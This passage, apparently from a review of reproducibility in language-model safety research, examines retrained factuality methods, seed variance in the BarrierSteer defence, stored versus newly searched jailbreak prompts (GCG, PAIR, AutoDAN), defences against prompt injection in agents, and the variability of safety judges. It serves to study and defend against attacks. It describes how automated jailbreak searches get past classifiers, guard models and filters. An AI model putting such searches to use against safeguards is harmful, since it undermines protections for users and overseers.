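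The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not reproduce. On AlpacaEval, a judge model compares two answers to an ordinary request and picks the better one. The published FLAME model won 51.2% of comparisons against ordinary training, and the retrained one won 37.7%. The substitute reward models and the newer judge, which replaced a retired one, may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the retrained model was already behind before the reward models were used. After the supervised stage alone, the factual version won 19.3% of comparisons and the ordinary version 26.1%. The rerun of that stage was also incomplete, because the team built it from 3,200 instruction prompts and left out the evaluation examples that the original study mixed in.

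With FactGRPO, the limit was computing power. Its reward is

r = S/(1 + T) + a·log(1 + S) + b·J

where S and T again count supported and total claims, J is a judge's verdict on relevance, and a and b are weights. The developers trained every weight of the model for about 3,700 steps on 40 processors. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps on two and trained only an adapter. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas the published figure rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. The average reward rose by only 0.014 over the run, while single batches fluctuated by up to 0.9, so training had hardly begun to have an effect. The team had predicted a small gain before testing, and it rightly presents the result as a limit on what a tenth of the budget achieves.

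FactGRPO is also the only method that the team trained twice in the same set-up. The first run left out the relevance verdict, and the team repeated the training with the full reward. On the same biographies, 36.0% of claims were supported in the first run and 34.2% in the second. This 1.8-point difference is larger than the 1.1-point gain over the untrained model, so the gain could easily be noise. On short questions, the totals barely differed, but about a fifth of individual answers received a different grade. Because the reward also changed, the gap between the runs is only a rough guide to the spread between seeds.

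The team omitted FAITH's final stage, which corrects answers with retrieved text, because the data and the settings for Llama-3 were unavailable. The developers later supplied the data and confirmed that they had lost the settings. The team's reinforcement learning covered about a fifth of one pass through the training questions. The gain of 0.33 points, compared with the published 1.20 for the version without the final stage, is therefore weak evidence about the method.

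FAITH allows a direct comparison between stored and rebuilt files. The method samples several answers to each question, uses how well they agree to estimate whether the model knows the answer, and writes this "knowledge state" into the prompt. The developers released their estimates for the test questions. Amatya and colleagues trained a new estimator, whose estimates agreed with the released ones on 87.5% of questions. Switching between the two sets, with everything else the same, changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points on any of four datasets.

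This result is weak evidence that the artifact is stable, because a component that hardly affects the output will pass this kind of test however badly a team rebuilds it. The retrained model made little use of the information. It almost never refused a question, even though the estimator classed between 17% and 56% of each dataset as unknown. Removing the state from the prompt changed accuracy by 0.9 points on SimpleQA and 2.3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

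Amatya and colleagues also trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them together. None improved significantly on the untrained model, with two small exceptions. The first was FAITH, whose one-word answers contain almost no claims that could be wrong, and the second was FactGRPO, whose gain of 0.017 in F1 disappeared under a slightly different recall target. All five used adapters, most with reduced training. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that a modest retraining will reproduce a method's gains, but it is much weaker evidence about the released checkpoints.

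### Five trainings of BarrierSteer

The reproductions in their original set-ups took 627 hours of processor time, 547 of them for FLAME, so training every method five times would have taken over 3,000 hours. Repeated training takes much less computation when it changes only a small network alongside the model. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of scores over several trainings for one such defence, BarrierSteer.

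BarrierSteer reads the model's activation at layer 20 and passes it to a set of small networks called barriers. A combined barrier value B(h) above zero means that the activation h looks safe. If the value is negative, a program makes the smallest change to the activation that satisfies

∇B(h) · u + αB(h) ≥ 0

Here, u is the change in the activation since the previous token, ∇B(h) is the direction in which B rises fastest, and α sets the strength. Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on about 2.75 million activations per model, taken from responses to 320 harmful requests under nine kinds of attack, and tested them on 80 other requests. The model's weights never change, so the barriers are the only artifact.

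The table shows attack success rates in percent. The fixed attacks are the nine kinds used in training, and the adaptive attack searches for prompts that work against the defended model.

| Model | Fixed attacks, no defence | Fixed attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 70 | 53.00 ± 23.00 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 0.83 ± 1.86 | 74 | 19.60 ± 2.61 |
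| Llama-2-7B | 6.06 | 1.28 ± 2.17 | 72 | 1.60 ± 0.89 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 0.66 ± 0.47 | 62 | 24.80 ± 1.79 |

On Ministral and Llama, the standard deviation under fixed attacks exceeds the mean. An attack success rate cannot be negative, so these runs cannot be scattered evenly around their average. If four of five runs score zero and one scores x, the mean is x/5 and the standard deviation is x/√5. Their ratio is √5, or about 2.24, the highest possible for five non-negative numbers. Ministral's ratio, 1.86/0.83, is also about 2.24, so one run must have scored about 4.2% and the other four almost exactly zero.

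The bad run looks worse in the results for single attacks. Under AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreak prompts, BarrierSteer on Ministral scored 6.50 ± 14.53. This is the same ratio of standard deviation to mean, so one training run let 32.5% of these attacks through and the other four stopped them all. A second team that loaded a checkpoint from one of the four good runs would not see the failure. Five runs are also too few to estimate how often training fails, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%.

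On Llama, the mean and standard deviation imply that the worst of the five runs scored between about 5.0% and 5.2%, compared with 6.06% for the undefended model. In that run, the defence removed less than a fifth of the successful attacks, although it removed nearly four fifths on average.

Tran and colleagues give the time for extracting activations, training and testing "per seed", but do not say what the seed controls or what varied between runs. The model always picked its most probable next token and the same classifier judged every response, so under fixed attacks the test should add very little variation. Most of the spread probably comes from training the barriers, through their random starting weights, the order of the training examples and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Two barriers can classify the training activations equally well and still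 slope in different directions at points between those activations, and the slope determines where the program pushes an activation. That could explain an occasional failure, but nobody has examined the bad runs.

The zero spread on Gemma does not prove that the barriers are identical either, because the score cannot vary once every build blocks every fixed attack. Under the adaptive attack, the same model had a standard deviation of 23 points, though part of that comes from randomness in the attack's own search. The number of runs is also uncertain for this attack. The undefended and once-tested rates are all even numbers, which suggests 50 test prompts. Five runs would then give averages in steps of 0.4, which does not fit the average of 53.00.

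A team that retrains BarrierSteer from the paper could also use the wrong strength, α. Tran and colleagues state that their main results use α = 0.01, but their fuller results show that this is true only for Qwen. The figures for the other three models match α = 0.1. On Ministral, α = 0.01 gave 8.57 ± 14.85, about ten times the main result. The spread is √3 times the mean, which is what three runs give when two score zero and the third, here at about 26%, does not. A second team that followed the text and hit such a run would get a result that differed from the published one because of both the unstable method and the wrong setting. Raising the strength hides the bad runs, but at α = 0.2 the defended Ministral refused 68% of harmless requests on XSTest, compared with 20% for the undefended model.

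For comparison, Tran and colleagues retrained Circuit Breaker, a defence that trains an adapter to divert the model's activations away from those that lead to harmful answers. Its average over the nine attacks was 30.19 ± 2.51 on Ministral and 9.91 ± 2.60 on Gemma, a much smaller spread relative to the mean than BarrierSteer's on Ministral or Llama. Here too, results can vary more for individual attacks than the average suggests. Under AutoDAN alone, Circuit Breaker scored 27.75 ± 11.74 on Gemma. On Ministral, BarrierSteer still did better despite the variation, since even its worst run, at about 4%, was far better than Circuit Breaker's average. On Llama, where few attacks succeed even without a defence, a single training run could make BarrierSteer look either excellent or nearly useless.

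A reported standard deviation of zero may simply mean that training was not repeated. In a separate experiment, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm and tested each on 1,120 prompts. They describe the results as averages over five runs, yet ten of the 14 have a standard deviation of exactly 0.00 around harmful-response rates of 3% to 7%. Five separately trained barriers are very unlikely to produce identical counts in ten categories, so these results probably came from single runs or repeated tests of one stored barrier.

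### A released classifier that is itself a retraining

A released checkpoint may not be the one that produced the published numbers. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) documents one such case. Its safety classifier was trained to withstand manipulated inputs, but the released version comes from a later training run that used the same recipe and seed with newer software libraries. The released version wrongly cleared 67 of 7,032 manipulated inputs (0.95%), compared with 0.81% for the original.

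The difference is about ten inputs. In the original study, two trainings with different seeds gave rates of 0.8% and 1.6%, a gap more than five times as large. For this classifier, a new seed changed the result much more than new libraries did, although one comparison of each kind is not enough to tell how large either effect usually is. The small change may not come from the libraries, because repeating the training on graphics processors can give slightly different weights even with the same software and seed. Repeating the training with the old library versions would have separated these two causes, but Kanwat did not do this. A team that downloads the classifier should compare its measurement with 0.95%, because 0.81% is the result of a different build.

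## Stored attack prompts compared with a repeated search

Most attack prompts come from an automated search that tries many candidates on a model, scores how close each comes to producing a harmful answer, and keeps the best. The search makes random choices, so two runs rarely end with the same prompts. A team that downloads the final prompts can skip the search, but it learns only how a model responds to those prompts, not how well the model would resist a new attack.

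### What JailbreakBench stores

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) set up a public repository of attack prompts because many papers had withheld theirs and websites that collected them had gone offline. The benchmark has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For each attack on each model, the repository contains the prompts, the model's responses, the judge's verdicts, the settings, the number of queries and the success rate.

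One reason to store prompts is that finding them can take a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues counted an average of 17 million tokens per request for GCG, an automated attack, at its default settings, or 1.7 billion for the whole benchmark. But PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts for another, takes about 34 seconds and three cents per request, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. A new PAIR search over all 100 requests would take under an hour and cost about $3, so saving time and money is a weak reason to reuse its old prompts.

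Query counts can also leave out stored work. A third attack, based on random search, needed an average of two queries per request on the chat model Vicuna. But it started from a hand-tuned template and a piece of text found in an earlier search, and Chao and colleagues did not count the queries used to develop either. A team that downloads this starting text and runs the short search has reused most of the attack. A full rerun would also rebuild the starting text.

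Stored prompts also make comparisons fairer. If two defences are tested on the same 100 prompts, neither can look stronger because the search for attacks happened to go badly. This advantage is smaller when comparing models, because prompts tend to work best on the model they were found on. GCG needs access to a model's weights, so Chao and colleagues ran it on Vicuna and sent the resulting prompts to OpenAI's models. The prompts succeeded on 80% of requests with Vicuna and 4% with GPT-4. Part of that gap exists because the search was run on Vicuna, though GPT-4 may also be safer.

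The 2024 maintenance plan put the prompts in their own GitHub repository and relied on outside contributors for new entries, which the maintainers could check by hand. Leaderboard submissions record the evaluation date and whether the model ran locally or through a hosting company, a choice that changed success rates by up to 3 points. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) took its 100 harmful requests from the benchmark.

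### The fall to 5% on GPT models

After JailbreakBench's GCG prompts were released, their success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. Chao and colleagues had already measured a 4% success rate on GPT-4, so the drop must have been on GPT-3.5, where the rate started at 47%. OpenAI could have changed the model or added a filter in front of it, but Chao and colleagues tested neither possibility.

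The fall is weak evidence of what a new search would find. A filter that recognises the published prompts, or text that looks like them, would stop the replay but leave the model as vulnerable as before to other wording. Better safety training could also cause the fall, and it would protect against new prompts too. To distinguish between these explanations, a team could run GCG on Vicuna again with new seeds and send the resulting prompts to GPT-3.5. If these succeeded about 47% of the time, the patch would have blocked only the published prompts. If they also failed, the patch would cover at least this type of attack.

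In the same study, prompts transferred from Vicuna succeeded on 4% of requests to GPT-4, while PAIR succeeded on 34% and the random search on 78%. The replayed prompts therefore greatly understated GPT-4's weakness, although the gap does not isolate the effect of searching on the target itself, because the attacks also differ.

### Measuring agreement with φ

Two searches can have the same success rate but succeed on different requests. The φ coefficient measures how well the two lists of successes agree. Let a be the number of requests on which both searches succeed, b and c the numbers on which only the first or only the second succeeds, and d the number on which both fail. Then

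φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

If the outcomes match on every request, φ is 1. If they overlap only as much as chance would produce, φ is 0.

Suppose two searches each succeed on 50 of 100 requests and share 40 of those successes. Then a = 40, b = c = 10 and d = 40, so

φ = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6

Both searches succeed on 50 of the 100 requests, but 20 requests have different outcomes in the two searches. An attacker who ran both and kept every prompt that worked would succeed on 60 requests. A stored set of prompts from one search therefore understates what repeated searching can achieve, even if its success rate is typical of a single search.

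### Three searches with different seeds

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search three times with different seeds on Vicuna-7B, with no defence in place. The search succeeded on about 74% of requests. The three pairs of runs had φ values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, a mean of 0.620. If each run in a pair succeeds on 74 of 100 requests, a φ of 0.62 means that both succeed on about 67, they disagree on about 15, and at least one succeeds on about 81.

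To see how much of this disagreement came from the judge, Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same responses judged twice. The two sets of verdicts had an average φ of 0.926, which corresponds to about 3 changed verdicts per 100 requests at the same success rate, so most of the 15 disagreements came from the search. Response generation was a smaller source of variation. When they resent 700 prompts, 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals, although the model always chose its most probable next token. They attribute this to near-ties between tokens, where tiny arithmetic differences from grouping prompts into different batches can change which token is chosen.

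The gap between 0.620 and 0.926 reflects an unstable method, since the model, code, requests and search settings all stayed the same. The instability mainly affects which requests succeed. If 15 outcomes change, each equally likely to change in either direction, the two success rates will typically differ by about √15, or 4 points. The overall rate is therefore fairly stable, but claims about single requests or small groups are much less reliable. Each JailbreakBench category has only ten requests, so one changed outcome moves its rate by 10 points.

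Agreement was lower on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more often. The search succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the mean φ was 0.304. By the same calculation, two runs would share about 6 of their 15 successes and disagree on about 18 requests. That is close to Vicuna's 15 disagreements, but far larger relative to the number of successes. The three φ values ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, and the highest came from the first two runs, so two searches are too few to estimate how repeatable an attack is.

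A repeated search can also turn into a replay by accident. In an earlier version of the study, a coding error gave searches against different defences the same sequence of random numbers. When a defence neither rejected a prompt nor changed the search's score, the program repeated the search it had already run without that defence. The lists of successes then agreed almost perfectly, apart from changes in the judge's verdicts. After correcting the error, Alotaibi and Ahmed checked the finished prompts and found that at most 2% were the same in any two runs.

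The repeated searches also changed the study's main conclusion. Alotaibi and Ahmed wanted to know whether different safeguards fail on the same requests. Excluding one safeguard that blocked nearly everything, pairs of safeguards had φ values of 0.488 to 0.646, but two searches with no safeguard agreed about as well. Much of the agreement therefore arises because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence, not because the safeguards share weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not have made this comparison with only one stored set of prompts per safeguard.

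### Stored prompts against a new defence

Stored prompts are less likely to work against a defence, because the attacker wrote them without knowing about it. Chao and colleagues tested several defences by replaying prompts found on the undefended model. The success rate of the GCG attack on Vicuna fell from 80% to 3% when a filter blocked improbable text. They call such figures a lower bound on an attacker's possible success rate, since a new search could look for prompts that pass the filter.

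Alotaibi and Ahmed searched for attack prompts on undefended Vicuna, replayed them against seven defences, and compared the results with those of prompts from a new search against each defence. The table shows attack success rates in percent for one set of searches.

| Defence on Vicuna-7B | Stored prompts from the undefended model | New search against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | Not applicable |
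| Filter for improbable text | 76 | 68 |
| Check for unusual tokens | 74 | 73 |
| Probe at an early layer | 76 | 73 |
| Probe at a middle layer | 75 | 73 |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 68 | 79 |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 54 | 60 |
| Separate guard model | 1 | 3 |

The replay gives a fair estimate for most of these defences, largely because they had so little effect. The text filter and the early probe blocked none of the 800 final prompts from the eight searches. Searching against them was therefore much like searching against the undefended model, and the success rates of 68%, 73% and 76% give a rough idea of how much results vary when the search is repeated. The new search has a clear advantage only against the system prompt, where it raised the success rate by 11 percentage points.

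On Llama-2, replaying the stored prompts would have been misleading. Against the voting defence, the stored prompts succeeded 17% of the time and those from the new search 53%. With the defence switched off, the rates were 15% and 42%. Alotaibi and Ahmed had started each new search from the final prompts of the undefended search, so it had more time to improve them. Most of the gap therefore came from better prompts, not from a weakness specific to the defence. The search on the undefended model had in effect stopped too early, and a fair comparison would give it the same total budget.

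The type of attack can matter more than the seed. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested one stored text that they added unchanged to every request. It succeeded on 32% of requests to Vicuna without a defence and on none with the text filter, which blocked every prompt containing it. The main search, which builds prompts from ordinary sentences, succeeded 72% of the time against the same filter. A team that had only the stored text would have concluded that the filter was a complete defence.

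Repeating only the main search would not have revealed the guard model's weakness either. The guard let through only 3% of attacks, consistently across three runs of that search. A second search method, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, succeeded against the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the budget. On undefended Vicuna, the second method succeeded only 22% of the time, much less often than the main search. The guard's low failure rate was repeatable but specific to one attack, so running a search with more seeds does not show how well a result carries over to other attacks.

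### Reruns and a code audit in *Blind, Not Weak*

All of these comparisons assume that the code works as intended. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) both repeated their experiments and audited their code, so their study shows what each check can find. They tested safety classifiers that screen requests to models that accept text and images. They used eleven attacks to disguise harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. The tests covered all 30 combinations of five classifiers, two models and three versions of the defence.

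Zhang and colleagues ran the whole grid twice more. No cell changed by more than 8 points on one model or 10 on the other, and the median changes were 3.0 and 3.5 points. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain the drift. Batching effects like those on Vicuna could have contributed, as could changes in the verdicts of the OpenAI-hosted judge model. The scoring rule may amplify such effects, because one changed verdict among eleven can decide whether a request counts as broken.

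The audit compared each attack and defence with its published description and found a coding error in two rival defences used as baselines. The program had given both defences the original, undisguised request, which a real defender would not have. Correcting this changed the attack success rates against these baselines by −4 to +7 points. The baselines did worse after the correction in three of four comparisons, so the error had mostly made the rival defences look better than they were.

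The correction was about the same size as the drift between runs, though the figures come from different cells because the two reruns covered the five classifiers and not the baselines. Repetition is still a poor way to find such errors. Rerunning the baselines with the old code would have given them the undisguised request every time, and anyone who noticed a difference of a few points would have taken it for ordinary drift.

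Rerunning the evaluation did not reveal a fault in the stored attack prompts. For one of the eleven attacks, a helper model had to translate each harmful request into another language. It refused 26 of the 100 requests, and the program saved its refusals as attack prompts. Every result on those requests, including the reruns, used this file. Only reading the prompts revealed the problem, and a count of the rows would have missed it. When Zhang and colleagues built prompts for 100 new requests with the same procedure, the helper refused 24 of them. A second team that rebuilt the file from scratch would therefore probably have got a similar number of useless prompts and a matching score.

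Zhang and colleagues left the file unchanged because repairing it would have invalidated every result that used it. To estimate the damage, they removed the attack entirely, which lowered the combined success rates by 0 to 6 points. They conclude that the fault overstates their defence's benefit by at most 6 points. However, 6 points isn't a strict limit, because removing the attack measures what its 74 working prompts contributed, not what the other 26 would have added. If those 26 had worked about as well, they would have added at most about 2 points, but the requests that the helper refused may differ from the rest.

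The new requests also provided a test closer to a full rerun, since each needed its own attack prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept every setting the same and found no significant difference between the two sets of requests in 32 comparisons, after correcting for multiple tests. With 100 requests per cell, each result has an uncertainty of 8 to 10 points, so this rules out large differences but not moderate ones. The agreement also doesn't show that the code is correct, because both sets went through the same program.

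Rebuilding did expose one error. The original sample of harmless requests, used to measure unnecessary refusals, covered only two of ten categories, so the researchers drew a balanced one. When they made the new images, they forgot to remove the request from the accompanying text, as the original procedure had done. A classifier that reads only text then blocked 74% of the harmless images, compared with 0% when the text was absent. The original files made it possible to trace the difference to this coding error, which could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the new sample.

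## Stored responses, new responses and changing judges

Even when the attack prompts are fixed, a safety score depends on the model's responses and how the judge labels them. A second team can check this part of an evaluation by recounting the stored verdicts, having a judge relabel the stored responses, or sending the prompts to the model again and judging the new responses.

### What each check can reveal

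Recounting stored verdicts can reveal arithmetic errors and questionable choices about which items to count. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how often judges change their verdicts when the safety policy is reworded without changing its meaning. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, often returned verdicts that the program could not read. Leaving these out put the rate of changed verdicts 7.6 points above the judge's ordinary inconsistency, while counting each one as a change put it 26.6 points above. Anyone with the verdict file can compute both figures.

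Judging stored responses again can expose a faulty judge, because the texts stay the same. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) tested a defence for AI agents against instructions hidden in the emails and web pages they retrieve. One model, gpt-oss-20b, sometimes wrote unusual Unicode spaces and dashes, which an automatic checker did not treat as ordinary ones. Converting these characters before scoring raised the defended model's score on harmless tasks from 85.2% to 94.4% of the undefended model's. Russinovich also rejected a language-model judge that gave different verdicts on identical texts and accepted 12 of 24 responses as correct when an exact comparison accepted only one.

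When stored responses are defective, only new ones can help. Russinovich first limited each of the agent's turns to 768 tokens, which cut off 45 of 172 attacked cases on the undefended model. A checker cannot distinguish a refusal from an agent that ran out of tokens before carrying out the hidden instruction. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, successful attacks rose from 62 to 80, and 16 of the 18 new successes came from those 45 cases. Judging the old responses again could not have found these 16, because the agent had never written the harmful part.

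The other 127 cases show roughly how much results ordinarily vary between runs. Nine changed from failure to success and seven from success to failure, although the model always chose its most probable next token. The rerun therefore changed about an eighth of these outcomes but moved the overall rate by less than two points.

### Why greedy decoding gives different responses

Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token, so with exact arithmetic, the same weights and prompt would always give the same response. But computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.008, so adding either small number to 1 separately rounds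 back to 1, while their sum is just large enough to round up.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and graphics processors (GPUs) split this work into parts. The split can depend on the type and number of GPUs, the batch size (how many requests the system processes together) and the version of a software library. A different split can change how the sums are rounded. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can decide which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

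Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. With bfloat16, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. The scores were much more stable than the text of the answers. In bfloat16, this model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points across set-ups. The standard deviation reached 9.15 points on another test, but that test has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a common choice in safety studies, the standard deviation was 0.9 to 1.9 points on three benchmarks.

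These tests covered mathematics and code, so they don't show how much an attack success rate would change. A near-tie between the first words of a refusal and those of an answer could change the verdict, while a near-tie later in the response will more often change only the wording.

Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit numbers for anyone who reports a single greedy run. This doubles memory use and running time, so they also offer a method that stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32, which needs 34% less memory than using 32 bits throughout. A team that reruns an old 16-bit evaluation this way will get more repeatable responses, but it will also change the evaluation's environment.

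Users of a hosted model control none of these settings. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that providers process many users' requests in one batch, so other people's requests can change the rounding. It cites the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this as a primary reason hosted models seem to give random answers. Custom software can produce identical outputs by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size.

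A provider can also replace the model or add a filter, as may have happened when the stored GCG prompts stopped working on OpenAI's models. Unlike rounding differences, such a change can shift every run in the same direction, so averaging over more runs will not remove it. It is still unclear how much library updates alone change safety scores, because Yuan and colleagues did not vary the library version and Mitra's comparison of two versions used faulty code.

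### Regenerated responses in *CounterSteer*

Russinovich's defence subtracts a fixed vector from the model's activations at every token of retrieved text, whether or not the text contains an attack. It could therefore make the agent worse at harmless work, such as summarising a web page. To measure this, Russinovich had GPT-5.4 compare the defended and undefended models' responses to the same harmless prompts. The judge labelled each defended response as equivalent, degraded or a different task, and the majority of three votes decided the label.

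The judge rated fewer than half of the defended responses equivalent in three of the four comparisons. Russinovich then ran the undefended model again on identical harmless prompts and had the same judge compare the new responses with the old ones. The table shows the share rated equivalent.

| Model and source of the retrieved text | Defended model | Undefended model, run again |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, web pages | 38.5% | 46.2% |
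| gpt-oss-20b, tool records | 52.5% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, web pages | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, tool records | 33.3% | 40.0% |

Even without a defence, only 40 to 64% of the new responses were equivalent to the old ones. A team that compared a defended model's responses with stored responses from an earlier run could therefore blame the defence for changes that would have happened anyway.

The judge was strict, so the low figures do not mean that the undefended model failed at the rest of the tasks. In a validation test, the judge rejected about a quarter of the pairs that a separate check had accepted, always over cosmetic differences in wording. It was not rejecting texts at random, because it had to accept at least 98% of identical pairs in every batch.

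Over all 274 prompts, the defended model scored about 9 points lower than the undefended rerun. Russinovich generated the defended responses in the same process as the responses they were compared with, but reran the undefended model in a separate one. Differences between processes therefore lowered only the undefended score, so Russinovich treats the gap as a lower bound on the loss caused by the defence. A second undefended run in the same process would be a better control.

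The result also depends on what counts as a match. When Russinovich ignored the prose and required the structured parts of the agent's actions to match exactly, the order on web pages reversed, with the defended models matching on 75% and 65% of prompts and the undefended reruns on 71.2% and 55.8%. He concludes that the defence preserves structured actions better and that its damage is in the prose. The separate process may explain some of the apparent advantage in structured actions, since it put only the rerun at a disadvantage.

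For his comparison of defences, Russinovich ran each one in a single process beside its own undefended baseline. Suppose the environment adds the same amount e to every rate in a run, and d and u are the rates with and without the defence. The difference within one run is

(d + e) − (u + e) = d − u

If the baseline comes from an older run with environment effect e₀, the difference is d − u + (e − e₀), and the last term looks like an effect of the defence.

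On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, the rate of successful attacks on the same undefended model ranged from 43.2% to 48.9% between runs. A weak defence that left the rate at 45% would appear 3.9 points better than the highest baseline and 1.8 points worse than the lowest. The choice of baseline hardly matters for *CounterSteer*, which lowered the rate on gpt-oss-20b from 47.5% to 7.9%. Pairing a defended run with its own baseline removes only the effects that the two share. Single responses can still differ by chance, so measuring small differences requires several paired runs.

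### How much the score depends on the judge

A judge can give different verdicts on identical texts. Weng and colleagues gave four small commercial models a written safety policy and records of what an AI agent had done, and asked whether the agent had behaved safely. They used up to 500 records per judge from two public benchmarks and asked for each verdict three times with the same prompt and greedy decoding. Two verdicts on the same record disagreed 0.7% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini. The disagreement rate for Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge, whose two sets of verdicts had a φ of 0.926, falls within this range.

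Weng and colleagues then reworded the policy. Three annotators had to agree that each new version kept the same meaning in six respects, including the policy's scope and exceptions. The researchers measured how often rewording changed a judge's verdicts in excess of how often its verdicts differed on identical prompts. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy produced an excess of 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Averaged over three kinds of rewording, the excess was between 1.1% and 7.6% for the four judges. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess, but its verdicts on identical prompts disagreed 6.3% of the time.

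Changed verdicts alter the score unless they cancel out. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, DeepSeek changed 141 of 200 verdicts, all from unsafe to safe, so its share of unsafe verdicts fell by 70.5 percentage points. The share fell by at least 32 points for every judge. A team that knows which model was the judge but has to guess its policy may get a very different score from the same responses. Such a rerun is incomplete, and the difference in scores is not evidence against the method under test.

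Judges also disagree with one another. Pairs of the four judges agreed on 63% to 88% of the records. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, a HarmBench classifier and one from StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 responses to harmful requests. Attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Comparisons between defences would still be fairly reliable if one judge were consistently stricter, but a bias that depends on the model can change which defence looks better.

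Luo, Liang and Xuan found a reversal of this kind in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026). They removed a model's refusals in two ways, by switching off features found with a sparse autoencoder and by ordinary steering. Two judges then scored the same responses. Llama Guard labels unsafe text, while a HarmBench classifier checks whether the response carries out the harmful request. The rates below count only responses that also passed an automatic coherence test.

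| Model and intervention | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 1,600 features off | 47.7% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary steering | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 1,600 features off | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,600 features off | 35.5% | 34.7% |

On the smallest model, the 2B, switching off features looks like the stronger attack when Llama Guard is the judge and almost useless when HarmBench is. Luo and colleagues accept HarmBench's result, and the model's mathematics scores support them. In comparisons where both methods disturbed the activations equally, the 2B model scored more than 40 points lower on a set of school mathematics problems with features switched off than with ordinary steering, which suggests that it could no longer give useful answers. Luo and colleagues' human check covered 101 responses from the 9B model, so it does not show which judge is right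 about the 2B model.

A judge's errors also accumulate when an attack makes many attempts, as Beyer and colleagues point out. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe responses as harmful and its errors are independent. If an attack makes up to 60 attempts and stops at the first response labelled harmful, it will report a false success on 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45% of requests that the model never answers harmfully. If researchers store only the response at which each attack stopped, the file will contain an unusually large share of these errors. A second judge will find fewer harmful responses in it, even if that judge is no more accurate than the first.

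Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges and having a person check about 100 responses whenever a study introduces a new attack or defence. A sample of that size is enough to catch a large bias but not a small one. If the person finds 5 errors in 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1.6% to 11%.

### When a proprietary judge is retired

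When a company withdraws a hosted model that served as a judge, researchers can still count its stored verdicts, but they cannot use the same judge to check them or to score new responses on the old scale. Amatya and colleagues faced this problem in their FLAME reproduction. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that records the exact version of the judge, the date and the settings. With this record, a later team can identify a withdrawn judge but still cannot run it.

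Stored responses can partly connect the old scale to the new one. In an invented example, the retired judge labelled 40 of 200 stored responses harmful, a rate of 20%. A new judge labels 36 of those 40 harmful, along with 16 of the other 160, so it gives the same file a rate of 26%. Let s be the share of the old judge's harmful responses that the new judge also calls harmful, here 0.9. Let f be the share of the old judge's other responses that the new judge calls harmful, here 0.1. If the old judge would give a rate of p, the new one should give

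q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

and therefore p = (q − f)/(s − f). If the second team's new responses score 30% with the new judge, the estimated rate on the old scale is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.80 = 25%. About half of the apparent rise from 20% to 30% comes from the change of judge.

The conversion assumes that s and f are the same for the new responses as for the stored ones. This is reasonable when the second team reruns the same method on the same model, but risky when it tests a different defence, because disagreement between judges varied so much by model and attack in Beyer and colleagues' comparison.

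Judges with public weights, such as Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier, can be rerun unchanged as long as someone keeps a copy. Russinovich used a hosted judge only to rate the quality of harmless work. Fixed rules determined whether an attack succeeded, so a later team can recompute the attack success rates after GPT-5.4 is no longer available.

### Withheld responses

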